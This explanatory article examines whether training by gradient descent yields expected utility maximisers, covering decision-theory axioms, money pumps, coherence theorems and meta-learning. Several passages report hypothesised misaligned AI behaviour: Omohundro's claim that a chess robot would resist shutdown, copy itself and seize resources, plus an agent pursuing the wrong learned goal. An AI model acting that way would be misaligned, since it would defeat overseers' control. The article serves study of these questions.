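# Does gradient descent turn capable AI systems into expected utility maximisers?

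## The question, and what counts as an expected utility maximiser

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that assigns a number, a utility, to every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in 1944. Economists have since used it to describe how people choose, and philosophers to describe how people should choose. Writers on AI risk adopted it as a model of very capable machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls expected utility maximisation the standard assumption about instrumental rationality (roughly, skill at achieving one's goals) in the machine learning and AI safety literatures.

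Nobody writes a utility function into today's most capable AI systems. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a network's parameters by small steps in the direction that improves its score, and they find out afterwards what kind of system they have. Researchers disagree about whether this tends to produce expected utility maximisers.

In December 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong called DragonGod asked, in a post that people still argue over, why some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, still treated expected utility maximisers as the central case of a dangerous AI. DragonGod doubted that training a network "by stochastic gradient descent to be generally capable" would make it "converge towards" an expected utility maximiser. ("Stochastic" means that each step uses a random sample of the training data.)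 One reason was that evolution had produced humans, who are generally capable optimisers but do not maximise expected utility. DragonGod suspected that the only way to get a capable maximiser might be to design one on purpose, but labelled the post "unsure" and invited corrections. DragonGod also treated the danger of AI as a separate question, since a system can seek power, as some humans do, without maximising anything in particular.

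### What training does

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the count at up to trillions. Developers choose a training objective, the quantity that training is to improve, and usually write it as a loss *L* that is low when the network does well. At each step a program works out the direction in which a small change to the parameters *w* would raise the loss fastest, written ∇*L*(*w*), and moves them a short way in the opposite direction:

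*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here η sets the step size. The procedure repeatedly finds a small change that helps and makes it, without ever comparing whole agent designs with one another.

Training gives the network a policy, a learned rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

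Language model training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human writing. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that came next, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the writing. This stage doesn't score the model on its effects on the world. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the network's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and, more recently, to make them better at mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

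Reinforcement learning trains a network to increase its average reward, which is an expected value, but it does not follow that the trained network itself maximises expected reward. Levine retells the standard counterexample, in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but when they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so nothing in the score made gradient descent favour the behaviour the designers intended. Gradient descent did improve the training objective, but someone had to move the coin to discover what the agent had learned to pursue.

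### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a delivery system gives a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives today, 6 to one that arrives tomorrow and 0 to one that gets lost. The slow route delivers tomorrow for certain, so its expected utility is 6. The fast route delivers today with probability 0.7 and loses the parcel otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An expected utility maximiser takes the fast route. If the chance of arriving today fell to 0.5, the fast route's expected utility would be 5, and the maximiser would take the slow route.

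It is fair to ask where the 10, the 6 and the 0 come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was that they need not come first. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and showed that, if those preferences meet four conditions, suitable numbers exist. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
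- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to a gamble between B and that same third thing at the same odds.

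Continuity is harder to accept when C is something terrible. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending the axioms, uses the example of $50, $40 and dying today. Continuity requires the agent to prefer $50 with some small enough risk of death to a safe $40. The essay answers the objection that this is absurd by arguing that people make the same trade whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10.

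The essay illustrates independence with a bet on a coin flip. A correct call of heads pays $10,000 and a correct call of tails pays $100, so heads is the better bet. Adding a 3 per cent chance that the organiser has to cancel the game should not change which bet is better, because the chance is the same whichever side the player backs.

Completeness is more controversial among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many of them deny that rationality requires an agent to have a preference between every two options.

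If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then by the theorem there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as great under L as under M. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. For example, multiplying the parcel utilities by ten and adding twenty gives 120, 80 and 20 but changes none of the agent's choices. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a negative utility has no meaning by itself.

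The theorem constrains the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their content. The agent may care about parcels, the number of paperclips in the world, or the happiness of strangers. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything.

### The Allais choices

The best-known violation is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. He offered people two choices.

| | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
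| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| | D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people take A in the first choice, because a million for certain is hard to give up, and D in the second, because 10 per cent and 11 per cent feel about the same and five million is a lot more than one. No utility function over amounts of money fits both answers. Preferring A to B means

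*u*(1m) > 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.89 *u*(1m) + 0.01 *u*(0)

and taking 0.89 *u*(1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(1m) > 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.01 *u*(0). Preferring D to C means

0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1m) + 0.89 *u*(0)

and taking 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1m), the exact opposite. The axiom at fault is independence. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of a million, C and D share an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and once the shared part is gone the two choices are the same choice.

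Results like this one led psychologists and economists to doubt that the theory describes how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* dates most of the experimental work from the mid-1960s onwards. Whether people who choose A and D are making a mistake is a separate question. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the claim that all rational preferences fit the theory.

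In the Allais case, "nothing, after turning down a certain million" may be a worse outcome than plain "nothing". If it counts as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the choices no longer contradict the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility* applies the same reasoning to a parent who has one old car and two children and would rather toss a coin than hand the car to either of them. It treats "my younger child got the car after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. The essay also acknowledges that if the description of an outcome can include anything, it becomes hard to name behaviour that the axioms forbid.

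### Three senses of the phrase

People in this debate use "expected utility maximiser" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

In the as-if sense, an agent is an expected utility maximiser when an observer can represent its choices as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes this kind of representation. Without a limit on what counts as an outcome, every system qualifies, because it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions it performs and 0 to every other sequence. A useful as-if claim therefore has to fix the outcomes in advance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does this by defining expected utility maximisation over a given set of outcomes. There must be a single function *u* on those outcomes such that, in any decision tree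 built from them, the agent follows a strategy with the highest expected *u* available.

In the predictive sense, which is stricter, an agent counts as an expected utility maximiser if we can predict its behaviour well, including in situations nobody has observed yet, by assuming that it maximises some reasonably simple utility function. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure.

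Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can see which end has the cheese. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it is after the cheese, with the assumed level of competence chosen to fit this mouse best, gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

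So the predictive sense comes in degrees and tolerates mistakes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for mistakes in another way. It describes an agent that reliably rules out a decision only when some alternative is better by more than a set margin, so its choices are predictable when the options differ greatly in value and unpredictable near a tie. Predicting behaviour in new situations is the harder requirement, because different scores can fit the same past behaviour. In the coin game, while the coin was always at the right, a score for going to the coin and a score for going right would have fit equally well.

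A system is an expected utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense if it internally represents outcomes, scores them, and chooses by the score. A conventional chess program does something close to this when it looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions at the end. A system can be a maximiser in either the mechanistic or the as-if sense without being one in the other. A lookup table that lists the best action for every situation is a perfect maximiser in the as-if sense, but it does no scoring internally. A program that scores outcomes noisily may make choices that no single utility function fits.

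Behaviour alone is poor evidence about mechanism. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may fail at a goal because it lacks ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version, the maze also contained a key that opened no door. The model still made the best available move about 97 per cent of the time, so one could predict nearly everything it did by assuming it was trying to reach the goal. But it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When the researchers decoded the network's internal activity, they recovered a rough map showing the positions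 of the model and the goal. The mechanistic sense requires such a map and also the scoring of outcomes, which they did not set out to find.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something closer to an internal goal. In a coding model, they located 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) whose combined output encodes the next step of a programming task before the model begins to write it. When they copied that encoding from one program into a half-written program in a different language, the model usually performed the same operation in the new language's syntax. By most ordinary standards, the encoding is a goal inside the network, but it represents only the next item on a list the prompt supplied, which is much less than a ranking of outcomes by a utility function.

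Which sense matters depends on the dispute. The argument that inconsistent agents will make trades that leave them worse off concerns the as-if sense, as does the dispute over whether a capable agent can have gaps in its preferences. Bales (2023) examines the first of these for advanced AI in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* Forecasts of what a powerful system would do with new opportunities need the predictive sense, as do claims that a language model's answers to a choice test show what it will do elsewhere. The dispute about inner optimisers, trained networks that themselves search for options scoring well on an objective, is about mechanism. Some work doesn't require settling the mechanism. For example, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats AI systems as agents that respond to incentives, the way economists study human incentives without knowing how the brain produces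 each choice.

### "Fixed" and "converges"

Some versions of the claim add that the utility function is fixed, meaning that the same function governs the agent's choices across contexts and over time. The agent can still act very differently as its circumstances and beliefs change, as long as it ranks outcomes the same way. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days, or who changes plans after learning that the forecast was wrong, has not changed what they value.

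The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply this, because it concerns one set of preferences at one time. An agent could satisfy all four axioms on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. Similarly, a language model might weigh honesty against politeness differently when it reviews code than when it consoles a user. We can always recover a single function by adding context such as "while reviewing code" to the description of each outcome, but this is the same method used for the Allais chooser, and each use of it makes the function less predictive.

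"Converges" is even less precise. It may mean that the optimum of the training objective, the best-scoring policy possible, is an expected utility maximiser. Mathematicians can sometimes prove or disprove this without training a network. It may mean that long training usually produces a maximiser, which depends on where gradient descent starts, what data it uses and which of several equally good policies it reaches. Or it may mean only that more capable systems come closer to maximising than less capable ones. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* cites a 2025 finding that AI systems' choices between pairs of options become more transitive and fit utility models better as the systems get larger. Such a trend could continue without any system becoming a maximiser, and the optimum could be a maximiser even if no real training run gets near it.

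Researchers have given several answers to DragonGod's question. Some argue that training and competition will remove inconsistency, because inconsistent agents lose things they want. Others expect training on a wide enough range of tasks to favour general machinery for pursuing goals, because separate habits for each task would not be enough. Shard theorists expect a mixture of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are each active only in some contexts. Another group holds that good performance in training leaves the question open, because it is compatible with many goals or with none. Some think the decisive changes come after training, when a capable agent notices conflicts among its own aims and modifies itself to remove them.

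## The argument that inconsistent agents lose what they want

The oldest argument for expecting capable machines to become expected utility maximisers is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. Whatever makes the agent more competent, whether its designers, its training or its own efforts, ought to remove this waste. An agent without it will act as an expected utility maximiser, at least in the as-if sense.

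The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, made the argument about machines that rewrite themselves. He argued that self-improvement leads them to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) concluded that, unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, even though nobody programmed it to.

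In a talk on the 2008 paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the rule behind these claims. Others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). By this he meant that the agent "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values".

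### A money pump, step by step

The simplest inconsistency is a circular set of preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences violate transitivity. Suppose the agent starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and would pay a penny each time to swap its slice for one it prefers. Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, but the loss is easier to follow if every swap has a fee.

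| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Slice afterwards | Money afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pineapple for mushroom, fee 1 cent | It prefers pineapple to mushroom | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Onion for pineapple, fee 1 cent | It prefers onion to pineapple | Onion | $0.98 |
| Mushroom for onion, fee 1 cent | It prefers mushroom to onion | Mushroom | $0.97 |

The agent now has the slice it started with and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has one cent left. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Accepting the trades is a dominated strategy, because refusing all of them would have left the agent with the same slice and more money.

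This counts as a loss only if the agent cares about money, but Yudkowsky notes that the penny can stand for the time the agent spends going in circles. The pump doesn't need a trader either. In an example he takes from Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The pump does assume that the agent judges each offer without considering later ones. An agent that foresaw the whole round could refuse the first trade, but it would then keep its slice even though it prefers the one on offer enough to pay for the exchange.

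Any consistent ranking of the toppings stops the loss. There are six such rankings, leaving ties aside, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

### From rankings to utilities and probabilities

A utility function needs numbers as well as a ranking, and Yudkowsky gets them from how much of one thing an agent will give up for another. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 1 orange and only 5 apples, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back two for one and three for the other. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values fits someone's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would leave them with more.

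The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives with the same money. Once he has made every such improvement, an observer can describe his choices by a single price per life, with some exceptions for projects too large for the budget. He may never have thought of such a price, and the idea might horrify him.

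An agent with inconsistent probabilities can also lose what it wants through the bets it accepts or refuses. Suppose an agent acts as though a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. If its probabilities instead added up to 0.9, it would value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99 and refuse to swap one apple for them.

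Yudkowsky illustrates the Allais choices with a switch and slightly simpler numbers. Setting A pays $1 million for certain, and setting B pays $5 million with probability 0.9. The switch starts at A, and in one minute a coin toss will decide whether the game goes ahead. Before the toss, A offers a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the Allais chooser pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game goes ahead, A again guarantees $1 million, and the chooser pays a second penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved a penny if the coin cancelled the game and two pennies if it didn't.

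Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not a proof. He refers readers to the Complete Class Theorem for what he considers the real argument, but admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The philosopher Elliott Thornley says in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the general claim.

### The Complete Class Theorem

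The statistician Abraham Wald proved this theorem in the 1940s. In its simplest version, the world is in one of finitely many states θ, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent observes data whose probabilities depend on the state, and a decision rule δ assigns an action to each possible observation. A loss function *L*(θ, *a*) measures how bad each action is in each state. The risk *R*(θ, δ) is the expected loss from following the rule when the state is θ.

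One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk, Σ π(θ) *R*(θ, δ), for some assignment π of probabilities to states (a prior). Wald showed that every undominated rule is a Bayes rule.

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. With treatment 1, the patient recovers immediately if they have the first disease but is ill for ten more days if they have the second. Treatment 2 does the reverse. Treatment 3 means six more days of illness either way. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two treatments gives an expected five days of illness with either disease, so it dominates treatment 3. Treatment 3 is also not the best choice under any prior. If the first disease has probability *p*, the expected days of illness under the three treatments are 10(1 − *p*), 10*p* and 6, and at least one of the first two is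 always 5 or less. If treatment 3 meant four days of illness instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice whenever *p* was between 0.4 and 0.6.

In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. The agent can choose between rules at random, which lets it reach every point between any two of them, so the set of available points is convex. An undominated point lies on the lower edge of this set. A flat surface touches the set there, and the tilt of the surface gives the prior.

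The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise and that it knows how probable each observation is in each state. With infinitely many states, it also needs technical conditions. Its strongest assumption is the loss function, which means that Wald's agent starts with a number for every outcome and already judges a gamble within a state by its expected loss. The coin toss beats treatment 3 only for someone who prefers an even chance of ten days' illness or none to six days for certain. So the theorem gives an agent that already has a utility function a reason to act on probabilities too, but it doesn't give a reason why an agent without a utility function must acquire one. The theorem also permits any prior, so a doctor who is certain that every patient has the first disease, whatever the tests show, follows an undominated rule.

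### A theorem about final states

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell derive an agent's values from its choices, without trades, money or an adversary. They use a version of a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices, in which chance plays no part, so the agent's action and the current state of the world fully determine the next state. The agent cares only about the state at some final time *T*.

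The value of a state *S* at an earlier time is then the best final value reachable from it, which one can calculate backwards:

*V*(*S*, *t*) = max *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1), taken over the states *S*′ reachable from *S* in one step

Suppose a policy moves to A from one state when it could have moved to B, and moves to B from another state when it could have moved to A. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A. So A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from each of them. If conflicting choices like these link all the final states in a chain, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other policy is optimal for some set of final-state values that are not all equal.

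One example is a robot that can reach any room in a building at every step but always stays where it is. It ends in the kitchen if it starts in the kitchen and in the study if it starts in the study, although it could have reached either room each time. Both choices are optimal only if the robot ranks the two rooms equally as final destinations.

In the toy theorem, the robot fails without a trader exploiting it, which answers the common complaint that nobody is going to run a money pump. Wentworth and Lorell also say that the result extends to nearly optimal policies, where a contradiction between A and B means that the two differ in value by at most a small amount.

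Still, the theorem excludes very little. A policy could contradict itself about 99 out of 100 final states and still be optimal for some values, as long as it consistently avoided the hundredth. The model has no uncertainty, so the theorem yields values but no probabilities, and *A simple toy coherence theorem* says that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof. The theorem also depends on ignoring everything before the final time, because if rewards can arrive at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. The paper concludes that coherence matters when an agent is optimising for distant results. A commenter on the LessWrong copy asked why anyone building a superintelligence should expect to get such an agent. Pretraining, at least, scores a language model on every token rather than only on the final result.

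### Where capability comes from

One reply to DragonGod's 2022 post gives a reason to expect agents that optimise for results, based on where systems get their capabilities. A conventional program gets them from the programmer, who works out in advance what to do. Language models, according to the reply, get theirs by imitating people, who do useful things and write about them. A system can also choose actions because they have the consequences it wants. The reply calls this consequentialism, and utility maximisation captures its essence.

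According to the reply, imitation combined with training on human feedback might produce a system that matched the best human at every task. Such a system would already be superhuman, since no person is the best at everything, but it could not go much further because it would have no way to extend its own capabilities. On this view, going far beyond human level would require consequentialism. DragonGod disagreed and expected that learning to predict enough varied text could by itself take a model well past human level.

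No one has tested whether systems trained only on imitation and human feedback would have stopped improving near the level of the best humans, because developers soon added reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. Models trained this way now outperform most specialists on some mathematical and programming problems. This fits the idea that results have to guide training at some point if a system is to go beyond its examples.

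It is less clear that the trained network itself must choose by results. The reply's author conceded that if someone calculates the expected utility of every action and stores the answers in a table, the consequentialism is in whoever made the table. Gradient descent could play the table-maker's role, selecting for good results and leaving a network that only carries out what worked. Another commenter pointed out that models trained on protein sequences become good at predicting proteins without imitating anyone who plans. The reply's author answered that evolution had done the selecting. If so, a model can benefit from a search for good results that happened entirely outside it. The author also accepted that several maximisers working together could choose by consequences without forming a single expected utility maximiser.

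### Would training remove the inconsistency?

Bales applies the exploitation argument to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do creative, scientific, economic and other cognitive work roughly as well as people. The argument needs three premises: that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss, that advanced AI will not be open to such trades, and that knowing an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict it. Bales rejects all three, though he adds that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than this version.

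The first premise fails because nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. An agent violates continuity if it will accept no risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of that outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01 per cent or of one in a trillion. The agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales thinks a capable AI might well be like this, for example if it treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. He suggests that a modeller could do without continuity, or assume it for simplicity without claiming that agents must satisfy it to avoid exploitation.

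The second premise matters more for gradient descent. Omohundro argued that a self-improving agent would notice its own losses and repair itself. A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own values, but gradient descent adjusts the agent to increase reward, so it discourages such losses only where they also lower the reward.

If the pizza agent's reward is the money it holds at the end of each episode, and its training includes traders who take it round the circle, it loses three cents of reward every round. Gradient descent will then tend to remove the circular preferences. If its reward instead comes from writing correct code, its preferences about pizza never affect the score and can stay circular indefinitely. Training could even create circular preferences. Bales describes a board of three people who decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to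 Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member is consistent. If these three people rated an agent's swaps by majority vote, training would reward it for going round the circle.

Bales notes that, with current methods, developers optimise systems only in the training environment, so we might expect these systems to come close to maximising expected utility only in similar environments.

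Bales also doubts that the benefits of immunity to money pumps outweigh its drawbacks. An inconsistency that nobody exploits does no harm, and to exploit one, an adversary would have to know about it and control something the agent wants. Such an adversary can usually lie or make threats instead, which also works on perfectly consistent agents. The taxi passenger and the robot that stays put show that an agent can lose out with no adversary at all. Bales grants this, but thinks it justifies only a limited immunity, which would probably arise naturally.

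Effort spent making a system consistent could instead improve it at something else, such as understanding the stock market. Exact maximisation also takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail, so a system would have to approximate it or use a cruder description. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce inconsistent preferences, yet many survive in fiercely competitive markets. Bales calls some of his evidence, including this example, "handwavey". The boards may survive because they seldom face a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

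He keeps a weaker claim, that the work of making a system capable will tend to bring it closer to expected utility maximisation than it would otherwise have been. He expects this effect to be strongest in situations the system is likely to meet, especially those where exploitation is a serious risk. For instance, an AI might look like a maximiser in most of its dealings with people and be inconsistent elsewhere. He doesn't claim to know how close to maximisation the system would get.

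### The twitching robot

Bales's third objection is that the conclusion would be uninformative even if it were true. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had developed this point in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Every system maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else, even Shah's example of a robot that constantly twitches. Nobody can exploit this robot, because it has no preferences that a trade could work against.

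Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent would look coherent to us, since it could notice any failure that we could. He disputes the step from coherence to danger. The usual fears are about agents with goals, which might gather resources or resist being switched off. The twitching robot does neither, yet it could even be intelligent, with an accurate model of the world that never affects what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the reason to expect goals comes from facts about what people build and how, which the theorems don't supply.

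Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to utility functions over the final state of the world, so it excludes the twitching robot's. This restriction makes the claim informative, but only about agents whose behaviour is mostly directed at final states.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument addresses which behaviours are logically possible, when it should address which are probable. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She also holds that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalise what it does.

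In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant's behaviour comes from a preference for gym access and a preference for money, which it weighs differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. The same purchases would not be wasteful by its standards if it valued that exact sequence.

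Grace expects the change to be modest and in a predictable direction. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and very unlikely to come to prefer some exact sequence of swaps. It will then pursue red and blue balls more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. So she thinks pressure towards coherence usually also pushes agents towards the goal-directed behaviour that worries Shah.

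Grace lists three ways the pressure towards coherence could act: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. Gradient descent belongs to the second, but she works through only the first and says she expects the others to be similar. One of her footnotes suggests an important difference between the first two. An AI might value red balls at fifteen dollars on Tuesdays and ten dollars on other days. These preferences are consistent, so the AI has no reason to change them, but an owner who would never pay thirteen dollars for a ball loses money every Tuesday and has good reason to retrain it. Retraining therefore corrects behaviour that fails the owner's standard, and can leave inconsistencies that do the owner no harm.

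Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences, so they barely apply to a system with no preferences at all. Omohundro and Grace both start from systems that have goals, and whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

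Bales thinks the way to make the expected utility model informative is to narrow down the utility functions an AI might have, using evidence about how developers train it or a general argument that simple functions are more likely. But someone who knew that much about an AI's goals might learn more from the goals themselves than from the mathematics. Bales would keep expected utility theory as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

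## The argument from training on many tasks

A second argument for convergence starts from the training objective and doesn't assume that there are traders or that the network already has preferences. Suppose developers train a network with memory on many different tasks, without telling it which one it is doing. The policy with the best average score is then Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected score given how often each task comes up in training and what the network has observed so far. Such a policy is an expected utility maximiser in the as-if sense, with the training score as its utility.

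Ortega, Wang and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind set out the argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They call training on many tasks meta-learning, because slow training by gradient descent produces a network that learns quickly within each new task. During a task, the network's parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts only through its memory.

### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

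At the start of each training episode, a program draws a task θ with probability *P*(θ). The network acts, observes the results and collects rewards, which add up to the episode's return. Training improves the average return over all the tasks:

*J*(π) = Σ *P*(θ) × E[return | θ, π]

The network can't see θ, so its next action can depend only on its history *h*, the actions and observations so far. Take all the training episodes in which the network reaches the same history. They come from a mixture of tasks, and the proportion of each task in the mixture is *P*(θ | *h*), the probability that Bayes' rule gives the task after those observations. The network can't tell these episodes apart, so it has to follow the same policy in all of them. It does best on average by taking the action *a* that maximises

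Σ *P*(θ | *h*) × E[return from here on | θ, *h*, *a*]

We get the policy with the highest average return by applying this to the last action of an episode, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Under the standard theory of subjective expected utility, someone with those probabilities and that reward should choose the same policy.

Among training examples that share a history, the tasks already appear in the right proportions, so gradient descent can fit a response to that mixture directly, and the network doesn't have to calculate the probabilities.

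The Complete Class Theorem allows an agent any prior, but in the training argument the prior is the mix of training tasks. Both arguments take the scores given to outcomes as fixed in advance. In the training argument, developers set the scores when they write the reward function.

### An example with two arms

A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice between uncertain sources of payment. Suppose the network gets ten pulls in each task and can choose between two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays 0.7 every time in half the tasks and 0.1 every time in the other half.

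| Policy | Return when B pays 0.7 | Return when B pays 0.1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Try B first, then keep the better arm | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The first pull of B yields an average reward of only 0.4, so an agent that considered only the next reward would never try it. Under the best policy, the agent accepts the lower reward to gain information.

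The value of the information depends on the training tasks. With *n* pulls, trying B first earns 0.6*n* − 0.2 on average and always choosing A earns 0.5*n*, so the two policies tie when there are only two pulls. If B were the better arm in only one task in ten, trying it first would earn an average of 4.84 over ten pulls, so it would be better to always choose A, which earns 5. A network that reached the optimum on the original tasks would therefore behave as if it believed that B had an even chance of being the better arm. If it were trained to the optimum on the other set of tasks, it would behave as if it put that chance at one in ten, though nobody would have programmed either belief into it.

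### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks learn the Bayes-optimal solution. They chose 14 kinds of task, each 20 steps long, for which they could compute that solution exactly. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits with random rewards. The networks were LSTMs, which carry a memory forward from one step to the next.

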